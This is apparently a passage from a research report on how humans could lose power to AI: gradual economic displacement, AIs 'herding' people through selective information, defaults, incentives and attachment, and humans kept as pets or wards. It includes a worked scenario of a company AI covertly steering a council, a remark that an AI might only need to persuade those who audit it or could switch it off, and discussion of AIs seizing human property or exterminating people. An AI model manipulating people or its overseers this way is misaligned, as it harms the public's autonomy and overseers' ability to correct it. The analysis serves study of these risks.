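But wages can rise and still collapse later. Smith discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise as long as there are tasks that only people can do. These tasks become more valuable as machines speed up the rest of the work. When machines are about to take over the last of them, wages fall abruptly. High employment in 2026 therefore does not rule out this outcome, even if firms are adopting AI quickly.

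The speed of the change depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate slowly and workers to move gradually into other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but researchers haven't yet worked out how to automate a job, a breakthrough could suddenly cut that job's pay. Meanwhile, workers in jobs that AI can't yet do might earn unusually high wages, which would raise the average wage and obscure other workers' losses.

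It can also be hard to tell that AI is replacing anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. If one accountant with an AI takes the clients of four others, the figures may just show an unusually productive accountant. Surveys of how many firms use AI can instead overstate replacement, because a firm may use AI without replacing anybody.

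Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly, for example by tracking the number of major business decisions AI makes or the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Both measures could rise for years while employment stayed high.

### Why institutions have needed people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have because institutions need them may matter more. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had to keep these people alive and reasonably cooperative. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

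Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and serve it. They do this because the customer can pay, usually with money earned by doing something useful for somebody else. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If most people stopped earning money and nobody gave them an income, businesses would produce for whoever still had money.

People could lose income and influence to different degrees. In *relative* disempowerment, they might be richer than they are today while most of the economy served purposes they neither chose nor understood. In *absolute* disempowerment, they couldn't meet their basic needs, even if the economy looked rich. Prices might change very unevenly, so a person could afford endless AI entertainment but not a flat.

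Some of the pressure to automate a job begins before AI can do it. Students may avoid a profession that they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop training people for it. The resulting shortage of skilled workers gives firms another reason to automate. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers, but not for AI.

Governments have depended on people in even more ways. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their subjects because they needed taxes and military service from them. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that could get revenue from AI companies and security from machines would have less to fear from its citizens.

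*Rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources, provide some evidence for this. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that such governments have little reason to look after citizens whose work they don't depend on. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services. Their citizens have fared much better in income than in political influence, so the comparison is stronger evidence that people could lose influence than that they could become poor.

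Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gains an independent source of income. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so a fully automated state would be a much harder test of those institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas can spread even if they harm the people who hold them, but they have always needed people to pass them on. A movement that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. If AIs wrote about ideas, passed them to one another and acted on them, a harmful ideology could outlive its human believers.

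Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023, is an early example of machines helping to preserve a cultural pattern. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. People were still choosing what to share, however. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

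Human culture might flourish even as it loses influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

### How one loss leads to another

People might hope to use one institution to repair another. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people would depend entirely on the state instead of on employers. Unlike workers facing a pay cut, people living on a state income could not strike if it were reduced, because they would have no work to withhold. They could still vote, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them.

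Companies could also use the money they made from AI to influence politics and culture. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing both to protect its sales. AI companies already have reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, and automation would give them more money to do so. If laws then favoured automation, the companies would earn still more.

Competition between countries makes the process harder to stop. A country that kept people working in its factories and ministries might preserve their influence but fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Its voters could reasonably reject that trade-off. Even if every country preferred that they all slow down, none would want to do so alone. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) identifies short-sighted policy as another mechanism.

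Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners' incentives lead to the problem. The researchers think the process could end in human extinction if people lost access to the resources they need to live.

Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, made a much more specific forecast in 2024. He estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. In most of these cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. That would require industries to become fully independent of people and then make the Earth unlivable within a couple of decades. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on change happening that fast.

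### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in their scenarios all make the problem worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, protest movements and new laws. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the fear of losing their jobs might cause an upheaval long before AI could replace them.

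He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*. It could stop automation, change its direction or send different countries down different paths. It could also end badly, because people might fight over AI without agreeing on what to do about it. But the possibility of one makes a smooth, unchallenged decline look less likely.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to resist and argue that these might fail. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them, but they may have little reason to use it then if wages are rising, as in Korinek and Suh's model. After wages collapse, people would have strong reason to resist, but threatening to stop work would no longer give them leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed if people act on a forecast that wages will collapse, which is the kind of reaction Jedlička thinks the scenarios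 neglect.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if there is no realistic way to reverse it. A legal right to take decisions back may not be enough to make it reversible. Governments might still have the legal right to switch off an AI that ran the food supply, but that right would be of little use if nobody could run the food supply without it. A reversible arrangement could therefore become permanent as people lost skills, even if the law stayed the same.

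### Could ownership protect people who no longer earn?

If most income goes to the owners of computing power, people could live on investments instead of wages. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. But most people own little capital today, so governments would have to redistribute it or give everyone a stake.

Even wealthy people might lose influence. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year, the higher of two rates Smith mentions, and AI-run companies reinvest all their profits. A family's investments also earn 20%, but it spends 2% of its wealth each year, so its fortune grows by 18%. After a century, the family is about 15 million times richer, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by about four fifths. If land prices rose as fast as the economy, the family could afford only a fifth as much land as before.

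The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a historical example, which Kulveit and colleagues cite. England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth and power at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but they lost much of their power to industrialists even though the law protected their property. Many of their descendants still lived comfortably, which is better than most of the outcomes this report has described so far.

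All of this assumes that AIs would respect human property. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more about sharing laws with future machines than about giving them human values. AIs would need laws to keep the peace and do business among themselves, and robbing humans might weaken the rules that protected their own property. Young people could similarly overpower pensioners and take their savings, but this would make everyone's savings less safe, including their own in old age.

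The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), rely more on trade. They argue that an AI with no legal rights may have good reason to attack first, because people could switch it off and could not credibly promise not to. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then start with small trades, and as the benefits grew, both would have more to lose from a conflict.

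This protection could fade as human work loses value. Suppose an AI could gain 5 units by seizing human property, after which all trade with humans would end. If trade brings it 1 unit a year, and it values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's, trading forever is worth 10 units, so it gains more by trading. If human work becomes so unimportant that trade brings only 0.2 units a year, trading forever is worth 2 units, and the AI gains more by seizing the property. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest while people still have something valuable to sell. Hanson's argument can still hold after human work ends, because it depends on what AIs need from one another.

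But AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while they took land from Native Americans, and this did not destroy the settlers' own property law. Hanson's argument is strongest if AIs can't easily separate human property from their own, perhaps because people and AIs own companies together. It is weaker if AIs can agree to deny property rights only to humans.

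Giving AIs property rights might also speed up displacement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AIs can own, since anything they own gives them influence over what the economy produces. But Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own things so that they have a reason to keep the peace. Whether letting AIs own property makes people safer may therefore depend on whether the greater danger is an attack by AIs or people slowly losing influence.

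*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, called an "A-corp". It responds to a similar objection, that A-corps might hasten gradual disempowerment and lead to extreme inequality, by arguing that the remedy is political, because humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. That is true at first, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still matter once governments no longer needed voters for anything else. *Position* allows for this problem by urging governments to pass its proposed tax on AI use while they still depend on their citizens.

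## Steering people through information, incentives and attachment

Herding requires an AI that aims to get people to do something in particular and steers enough of them into choosing it, whereas displacement can happen without anyone intending it.

A shepherd with one dog can move several hundred sheep without touching any of them. Sheep back away when a dog comes within a certain distance and stop when it retreats, so the dog steers them by where it stands. They also crowd together when they feel threatened, which lets the dog move them as a group. Shepherds can also steer sheep without frightening them. A rattling feed bucket will bring sheep across a field, a closed gate leaves them only one way to go, and a bottle-fed lamb will follow the person who fed it. Shepherds also used to hang a bell on a tame male sheep because the rest of the flock would follow it.

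Some of this steering keeps working after the shepherd stops. On some unfenced British hills, lambs learn from their mothers which part of the hill to graze, and later teach their own lambs. The flock stays there out of habit, without any genetic change.

Each method has a counterpart that an AI could use on people.

| Method | With livestock | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and information | The dog's position makes one direction seem safer | The AI chooses which facts, risks and forecasts people hear about |
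| Barriers | Gates and fences close off some routes | The AI decides which option is the default and which takes extra effort |
| Food | A feed bucket draws the flock | The AI pays for some kinds of work, research and building but not others |
| Attachment | A hand-reared lamb follows its keeper | People come to trust the AI as an adviser or companion |
| Leaders | The flock follows the animal with the bell | The AI helps people who already agree with it to gain audiences and office |

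An important limit of the comparison with sheepdogs is that people, unlike sheep, can study how someone is steering them, publish what they learn and change the law.

The idea of ruling as herding is ancient. In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea first defines the statesman as a herdsman of featherless, two-legged animals. He then notices that a cowherd feeds his cattle, treats their illnesses and arranges their breeding himself, while farmers, bakers and doctors could all claim to look after the human herd. He therefore speaks of caring for people instead of rearing them. He calls this care tyranny if the ruler imposes it by force, and statesmanship if people accept it willingly.

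Herding in the present sense falls mostly on the willing side of Plato's line. But an AI that influences what people know can also influence what they are willing to accept, so their consent may reveal little about whether the arrangement is good for them. (Whether willing subjects are free is a further question, which also arises for pets and wards.)

### Getting a policy adopted without breaking a law

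Suppose an AI that manages a company is trying to get more computing power. It needs a regional council to open farmland to data centres, and most residents have no strong opinion about this.

Many of them already ask the company's AI assistant about jobs and electricity bills. It answers truthfully but mentions tax revenue more often than water use. The company also gives the council free planning software that makes data centres the default use for land near power lines. Officials can change the setting, but few look at it.

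The company then offers to build a swimming pool and gives nearby households cheaper electricity, so residents have something to lose if the council rejects the policy. The AI finds a popular farmer who sincerely favours the scheme and helps her write speeches and prepare for interviews. She later wins a seat on the council. A resident worried about noise asks the assistant whether he should object. It helped him through his divorce, so he takes its answer more seriously than he would a leaflet.

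None of this requires a lie, a bribe or a threat, and human lobbyists already do much of it. Unlike them, one AI could talk separately with every resident, see which approach worked and coordinate all the methods at once.

An AI could influence a political decision by persuading only a small share of the people it talks to. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with an AI, in most cases about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Persuasive conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in another. If an AI had such conversations with 10,000 residents about a data-centre petition, the lower rate would produce 1,280 extra signatures.

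The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The AI could therefore make support for data centres look stronger by mobilizing a sympathetic minority, without changing many minds. But the researchers paid participants, and getting 10,000 unpaid residents to spend seven minutes discussing planning policy would be much harder.

The plan also assumes that the AI has a goal that depends on what people do, that people respond roughly as it predicts, and that no rival AI or public institution cancels out its efforts. Most of the available evidence concerns the second assumption.

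### How well AI persuades

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

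The AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by an average of 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group. Many returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

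AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. Participants were very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

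An AI could therefore herd people by supplying more arguments than anyone could check, even if those arguments were no subtler than the best human advocates' own. Requiring it to tell the truth might not reduce its influence much, since accurate claims were about as persuasive as false ones.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

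These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

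One conversation is therefore a weak way to steer somebody for a year. But people talk to AI assistants repeatedly, and the experiments did not test whether further conversations would renew the effect, add to it or teach people to ignore it. The case for herding depends more on the answer than on AI's lead over the debaters.

We also can't apply the figures directly to a whole population. The participants were online volunteers who agreed to talk to strangers, and people who avoid such conversations may react differently. A friend or family doctor may be harder to out-persuade than even a skilled stranger. The researchers also told the AI what to argue for, so their results show what AI can do on instruction but provide no evidence that an AI would start steering people for its own purposes.

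However, an AI with such a purpose might need to persuade only the few people who audit it or decide whether to switch it off, and it may talk to them every day.

### Choosing for people who have no firm opinion

People are probably easiest to steer when they start with no strong preference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored.

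| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored title |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored titles | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intention | 40.7% |

Listing the sponsored titles first had little effect, but trying to persuade people to choose them had a large one. Defaults might still be useful for steering, because listing a title first doesn't make it a default. A default takes effect if somebody does nothing, as with the setting in the council's planning software, whereas these readers had to pick a book in every case.

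Hiding the intention made the chatbot less persuasive, but only about 15% of participants in that group noticed any bias. An AI trying to avoid resistance might accept this trade-off. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and those who had talked to a promoting chatbot were about as likely to keep it as the others. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had first kept it still wanted it. The stakes were very low, and people might check more carefully before choosing a house or a government.

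Warnings can work better than they did here. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Reading it cut the change in their attitudes by about 48%. The larger of the study's two experiments was about denser housing and zoning reform, a subject close to the data-centre case.

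The two studies differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why a warning helped with politics but not with books. People may defend a political opinion harder than a preference between novels. Orchinik and Rand's paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and they did not test whether the protection lasts. Still, their result counts against the assumption that people respond predictably. A plan based on how people react today could lose half its effect once they have read a paragraph about it.

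### How readily people follow advice

An AI has less need to persuade people who already ask it what to do. In a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, 2,302 people discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% said they had followed its advice, although it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. People may exaggerate how far they follow advice, and some may have intended to do the same thing anyway.

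In three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school tested whether people follow wrong advice from AI (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. In the first experiment, those who opened it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who worked alone got about 46% of the questions right, compared with about 31% when the chatbot gave faulty advice. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

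*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. This could help a herder, because people who admit they don't know may look for a second opinion. However, the researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

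Extreme deference appears to be rare in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

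Some users asked the AI for permission to make everyday decisions and called it "Master". Others sent partners or relatives messages that it had written, then regretted it because the words did not sound like their own. The study found signs of regretted or out-of-character actions in 0.018% of conversations, but the true rate may be higher because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person came to rely on the AI over several months.

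Longer-term studies of attachment have mixed results. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people became slightly more willing over repeated sessions to take a chatbot's advice. But those whose chatbot used personal information about them started out less willing than the rest, so an AI that knows a lot about someone doesn't automatically gain their trust.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with distinct personalities, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. It links sustained companionship with an AI to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Someone with fewer human friends would also have fewer people to ask for a second opinion. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey, so even a strong attachment to an AI can end. The people who did not answer the second survey may have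 differed from those who did.

### Movement that only looks directed

Many people could come to depend on AI without any AI steering them toward it. Similarly, sheep wear paths into a hillside that look planned, although each animal just took the easiest way to the next patch of grass.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests how this could happen with chatbots. Users often asked for a verdict or a ready-made message, the AI provided it, and they rated these conversations higher than average. If developers trained models on such ratings, the models might learn to encourage deference even though neither the developers nor the AI wanted it. The researchers tested part of this explanation with a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common risky answers were. The ratings are an incentive, but the test did not show that training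 strengthens the behaviour.

Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer, describes a more extreme version. In *Domination*, he defines artificial general intelligence as any artificial intelligence that can dominate humans. He expects one to emerge without anyone designing it, and to be "brutally stupid". It would use people to maintain the power grid because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate, and would keep them from resisting by giving them things they like. It would feel nothing about them and have no intention of ruling them. Butterick compares it to an advertising network that has gone rogue.

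Advertising systems show that software can influence people without understanding them, since it can try thousands of messages and repeat the ones that get clicks. It is less clear how a stupid system would survive determined opposition once people noticed it. If it wasn't steering people toward any particular outcome, its effects would also count as the undirected loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

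Putting different obstacles in the way of a movement and seeing whether the same outcome keeps returning can help to distinguish herding from drift. A shepherd who finds a gate locked takes the flock another way. Suppose the council in the example replaces the company's planning software. If support for data centres then falls, the software may have been the whole cause. If the company immediately doubles its sponsorship and support recovers, someone or something is probably pursuing that result. An advertising system would also adapt to obstacles, but only to keep getting clicks, wherever that led people politically.

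Better defaults, warnings and training methods may be enough to correct drift, but a herder would look for ways around them, so people would have to change its goals or take away its power to act.

### Rivals and institutions

An AI may have less influence over people when another is steering them in a different direction. If equally persuasive AIs argue for and against data centres, for example, their effects might largely cancel out. Cheap persuasion could even help a small residents' group against a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility for charities and grassroots campaigners.

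They also give two reasons to doubt that this balance would hold. Wealthy organizations might have better AI than their opponents. Even if everybody could use the same systems, the companies that built them could decide which positions the systems argue for. Attachment is another obstacle, because people who take all their questions to one trusted assistant may never hear a rival assistant's arguments.

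Competing AIs might also agree on what matters most to them. Two companies' AIs could fight over which gets a region's new data centre while both wanting it built. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, AIs with different final goals may all want more electricity and fewer restrictions. Their competition would protect people only where their interests conflict.

Institutions can interfere with steering more reliably. Courts hear both sides, elections allow secret votes, and a council can refuse free software from companies that need its permission. These protections rely on people who can reach a judgement without consulting the same AI. If the councillors, the journalists and the residents' lawyer all ask it to summarize the evidence, they may seem to check each other independently while sharing the same bias.

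### Skorup's case for domestication over extinction

Brent Skorup, who writes on technology policy, argues in his Mercatus Center essay *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* that advanced AI is far more likely to domesticate humans than to exterminate them. He uses "domestication" loosely to mean dependence and submission, which covers much of what this report calls herding.

Skorup's first reason is that AI needs people to look after it. Without them, nobody would pay for the servers, squirrels would chew through cables and cooling fans would break. His second reason is that people would fiercely resist extermination. Millions would destroy computers and robots, and others would retreat to mountains and islands to fight a guerrilla war for generations. An AI clever enough to want to survive would foresee this and look for a safer strategy.

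He expects AI to create several AIs with different approaches, each of which would find and reward human "champions". AI would also make life easier for most people who obeyed the rules. Banks and transport companies might refuse to serve dissidents and offenders, while everyone else travelled in driverless taxis. By the time people wanted to get rid of AI, too many would depend on it, just as too many now depend on motorways whose construction destroyed neighbourhoods.

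The argument is persuasive for an AI that has only recently become powerful. Such an AI would have a lot to lose in a war, and people already accept much surveillance in return for convenience. But neither of Skorup's reasons is permanent, because the AI would no longer need people for upkeep once robots could repair cables and build chips, and would no longer fear resistance once it could win quickly.

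Successful herding would also make resistance easier to defeat, because people who had relied on AI for food, medicine and defence for two generations would be poor guerrillas. If the AI had chosen herding because force was too difficult or risky, that reason might no longer hold once people were this dependent.

Skorup compares the process to how people turned fierce wolves into loyal dogs. Dogs did well, but people wiped out wild wolves across much of Europe and the United States, using guns, traps and poison to protect farmers' livestock. The comparison therefore suggests that AI could exterminate people or domesticate them.

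An AI that no longer feared resistance would not necessarily kill people, because it would also have less need to defend itself against them. The outcome would depend on questions on which Soares and Christiano disagreed, such as whether the AI wanted the resources people use and whether it cared about people even slightly. Skorup's argument does not cover such an AI.

### Is herding only a stage?

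Herding may be only a step towards another relationship, as in Stock's story of an AI that switches itself off once people have built everything it needs. An AI steers people because it needs their labour, votes or permission, and it needs none of these once it has its own factories and nobody can stop it. It might then turn to ranching if it still wanted something that only people could produce. Otherwise it could remove, keep or ignore them.

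An AI that needed nothing from people might still have to care what they do. People could build a rival superintelligence, damage its equipment or settle on land it wanted. Farmers in parts of Africa hang beehives along their fences to keep elephants, which avoid bees, out of their crops. They want nothing else from the elephants. An AI could likewise steer people away from certain places and technologies indefinitely, and this might take much less effort than guarding or confining them.

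This kind of herding could last only if the AI had a reason to leave people alive. Soares argued that killing them would be easier than watching them forever, and an AI that gave no weight to their survival might agree. Farmers put up with elephants partly because the law protects the animals and other people value them. Permanent herding would similarly require either an AI that cared a little about humans or other powerful parties that made it spare them.

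Without such a reason, herding would last only as long as the AI depended on people, which could be decades if robots were slow to replace human workers. People would have some power during that time, because the AI would need their cooperation. They would be most likely to use that power if they noticed the steering early, while they could still run power stations, farms and governments without the AI's help.

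## Humans kept as pets, exhibits or wards

An AI that valued something about people might go on supporting them long after it stopped needing their work. Keeping could last much longer than ranching or most kinds of herding, because better machines would not remove the AI's reason for doing it. What people's lives were like would depend on what the AI valued. A pet dog, a zoo gorilla and a hospital patient are all looked after, but they lead very different lives.

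### What a keeper might value

Suppose a woman living under such an AI wants to sail alone across the Pacific. The voyage would take months and might kill her.

If the AI valued people for their *company*, it would have a reason to stop her, because it would lose her company. It would favour people who were cheerful and fond of it, and it might need only a few of them. Its affection would not guarantee their health either. People adore pugs, but breeders have given them such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. An AI might also find an altered likeness of a person better company, as Soares feared.

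An AI that valued people out of *curiosity* might let one of them go to see how she coped. Its interest could fade once it understood people well enough. *Heritage* is a more durable motive, since museums keep paintings that they have already photographed in detail. But curators also try to stop things from changing, and an AI that wanted to preserve life as it was in the 2020s might forbid people to cure ageing. It might also keep only a few people, since a museum needs only a few examples of anything.

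If the AI valued human *welfare*, people would be its wards. It would care for the old and the ill, whom a rancher would have no direct reason to support. It might also forbid the voyage or send a rescue ship to follow her. Much would depend on how it defined welfare. If it counted only pleasant experiences, it might give her a convincing simulation of the Pacific instead of the real voyage.

Only an AI that valued human *wishes* would have a reason to let her sail without a rescue ship if she wanted to. It would also have a reason to let people leave its care altogether. But wishes conflict, and her children might beg the AI to stop her. An AI that can influence what people want could also satisfy them by making them want less. To protect her freedom, it would have to care how she came to have her wishes as well as whether they were fulfilled.

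One AI could have several of these motives, just as people keep dogs for company and also pay for the dogs' surgery. The motives would matter most when they conflicted.

### Comfort and the cat flap

In the Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) compared the lives of different pets. He began with his own dogs, who have good food, free health care, toys and affection, and then described five ways people might live with AI.

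| Life | What the AI does | What people can refuse or leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | Orders the groceries, detects illness before symptoms appear, and keeps people stimulated and sociable | Less and less, because they stop providing for themselves and come to depend on it |
| **Cat** | Helps without supervising | They can ignore it, turn it down or go |
| **Reptile** | Provides structured surroundings | They choose freely in some matters, within boundaries that somebody else designed |
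| **Bird** | Keeps people safe and leaves them their creativity and intelligence | They cannot get out of systems too rigid to adapt to them |
| **Fish** | Engineers their whole world | Nothing, and they stay healthy only while the system works |

Being able to leave helps to protect one's comfort, even under a keeper who means no harm. A cat that spends the night hunting and crossing roads may be less comfortable than a dog, but if its owner becomes careless, it can catch mice or move in with a neighbour. A fish in a tank has no such protection, and a fault in the pump can kill it while its owner is away.

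The freedom to leave, like a cat flap, is useful only if there is somewhere to go, and the AI could take it away. People would need land and food that the AI did not control, and would need to know how to farm. Rival AIs might offer refuge, as in Thompson's model. If a single AI controlled everything, it could set aside a territory for people who wanted to leave, but the territory would last only as long as the AI allowed.

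People can also refuse a service without leaving. Jones is concerned more with products that companies already sell than with superintelligence, and his main example is technology for old people. Sensors in the home track someone's movements, detect falls, work out daily routines and call for help, which families find reassuring. But suppose a man of 85 stops cooking, the sensors report it, and his daughter arranges a carer he doesn't want. If the sensors are a condition of his staying at home, he can't easily refuse them.

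His colleagues at Swansea University worked with older people on an alternative that gave residents information about how they used their homes. The information took the form of heat maps, physical objects and stories written by AI, and the residents interpreted it themselves. The man in the example could then notice that he had stopped cooking and decide whether it mattered. Jones would like AI designers to leave people more choices like this, even when the results are inefficient. He calls this "human re-wilding", after the practice of letting land recover by interfering with it less.

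### A small share for ever

In the most minimal form of keeping, AIs would give humanity a small share of the universe and protect it there. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, presents this as a likely outcome if companies continue on their present course and soon build AI that can advance technology without human help. The essay assumes that AIs would care at least slightly about human welfare. That might be enough, because sparing humanity would take so little of their resources.

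The essayist expects people to live well within this share. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of producing something useful, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to run anything like a factory farm. Looking after people and preventing them from becoming dangerous would take only a fraction of the resources the superintelligence had set aside for them.

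By today's standards the share could be enormous. The essay estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth would be four galaxies, and even a trillionth would contain hundreds of millions of stars. People would still lose nearly everything they might otherwise have had. They could never grow as capable as the strongest AIs, because they would not have enough matter to build comparable minds. After the stars had burnt out, people's supplies would also run out sooner.

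The argument that people would be useless to an AI explains why it would not farm them, but doesn't rule out other mistreatment. Pugs have trouble breathing because their owners like flat faces, not because anyone profits from their labour. An AI that valued people as exhibits or companions might harm them in a similar way. The expectation that these people would live well therefore depends mainly on assuming that the AI would care about their welfare.

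The essayist thinks that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might make AIs care this much. If people discovered a civilization of intelligent octopuses, most would not want it to die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no effort. A commenter doubted that AIs would do better than people by learning from human data, since people have treated indigenous peoples badly and let many species die out. Another commenter answered that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to save us.

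People would have no control over how an AI spent that fraction. The commenter who raised the human record recalled Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving the Earth its sunlight would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars. Billionaires can easily spare this much, yet most people never receive it. Jeff Bezos did have engines from the Apollo 11 rocket raised from the seabed for the Smithsonian, which has some value to the public, but the public did not choose the gift. An AI might likewise spend humanity's share on something people did not choose, such as storing scans of human brains.

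The essay also defines "the future of humanity" broadly enough to include minds that were never human, as long as they developed from our civilization. In the comments, its author accepts that a stingy AI might let everyone alive today die, which would be removal for them, and later restore humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The new people would need someone to grow up with, so the AI would have to start with a fake society of other AIs pretending to be human.

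An AI could value people enough to keep them alive but not enough to give them real power, and the range between those two points may be wide. It could be willing to give people a thousand times what they needed to survive and still have no interest in their opinions. Another commenter thought the balance was delicate, and that people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources but might get some real power if AIs valued them slightly more.

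### The Shepherd Test

Before an AI has any power over people, its treatment of weaker agents might show what kind of keeper it would be. *The Shepherd Test*, a 2026 conference paper by Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney of IBM Research, proposes scoring an AI from 0 to 1 on each of four measures: how readily it helps weaker agents when this brings it no direct benefit, how far it manipulates them for its own ends, how far it uses them as tools, and how well it reasons about its effect on them.

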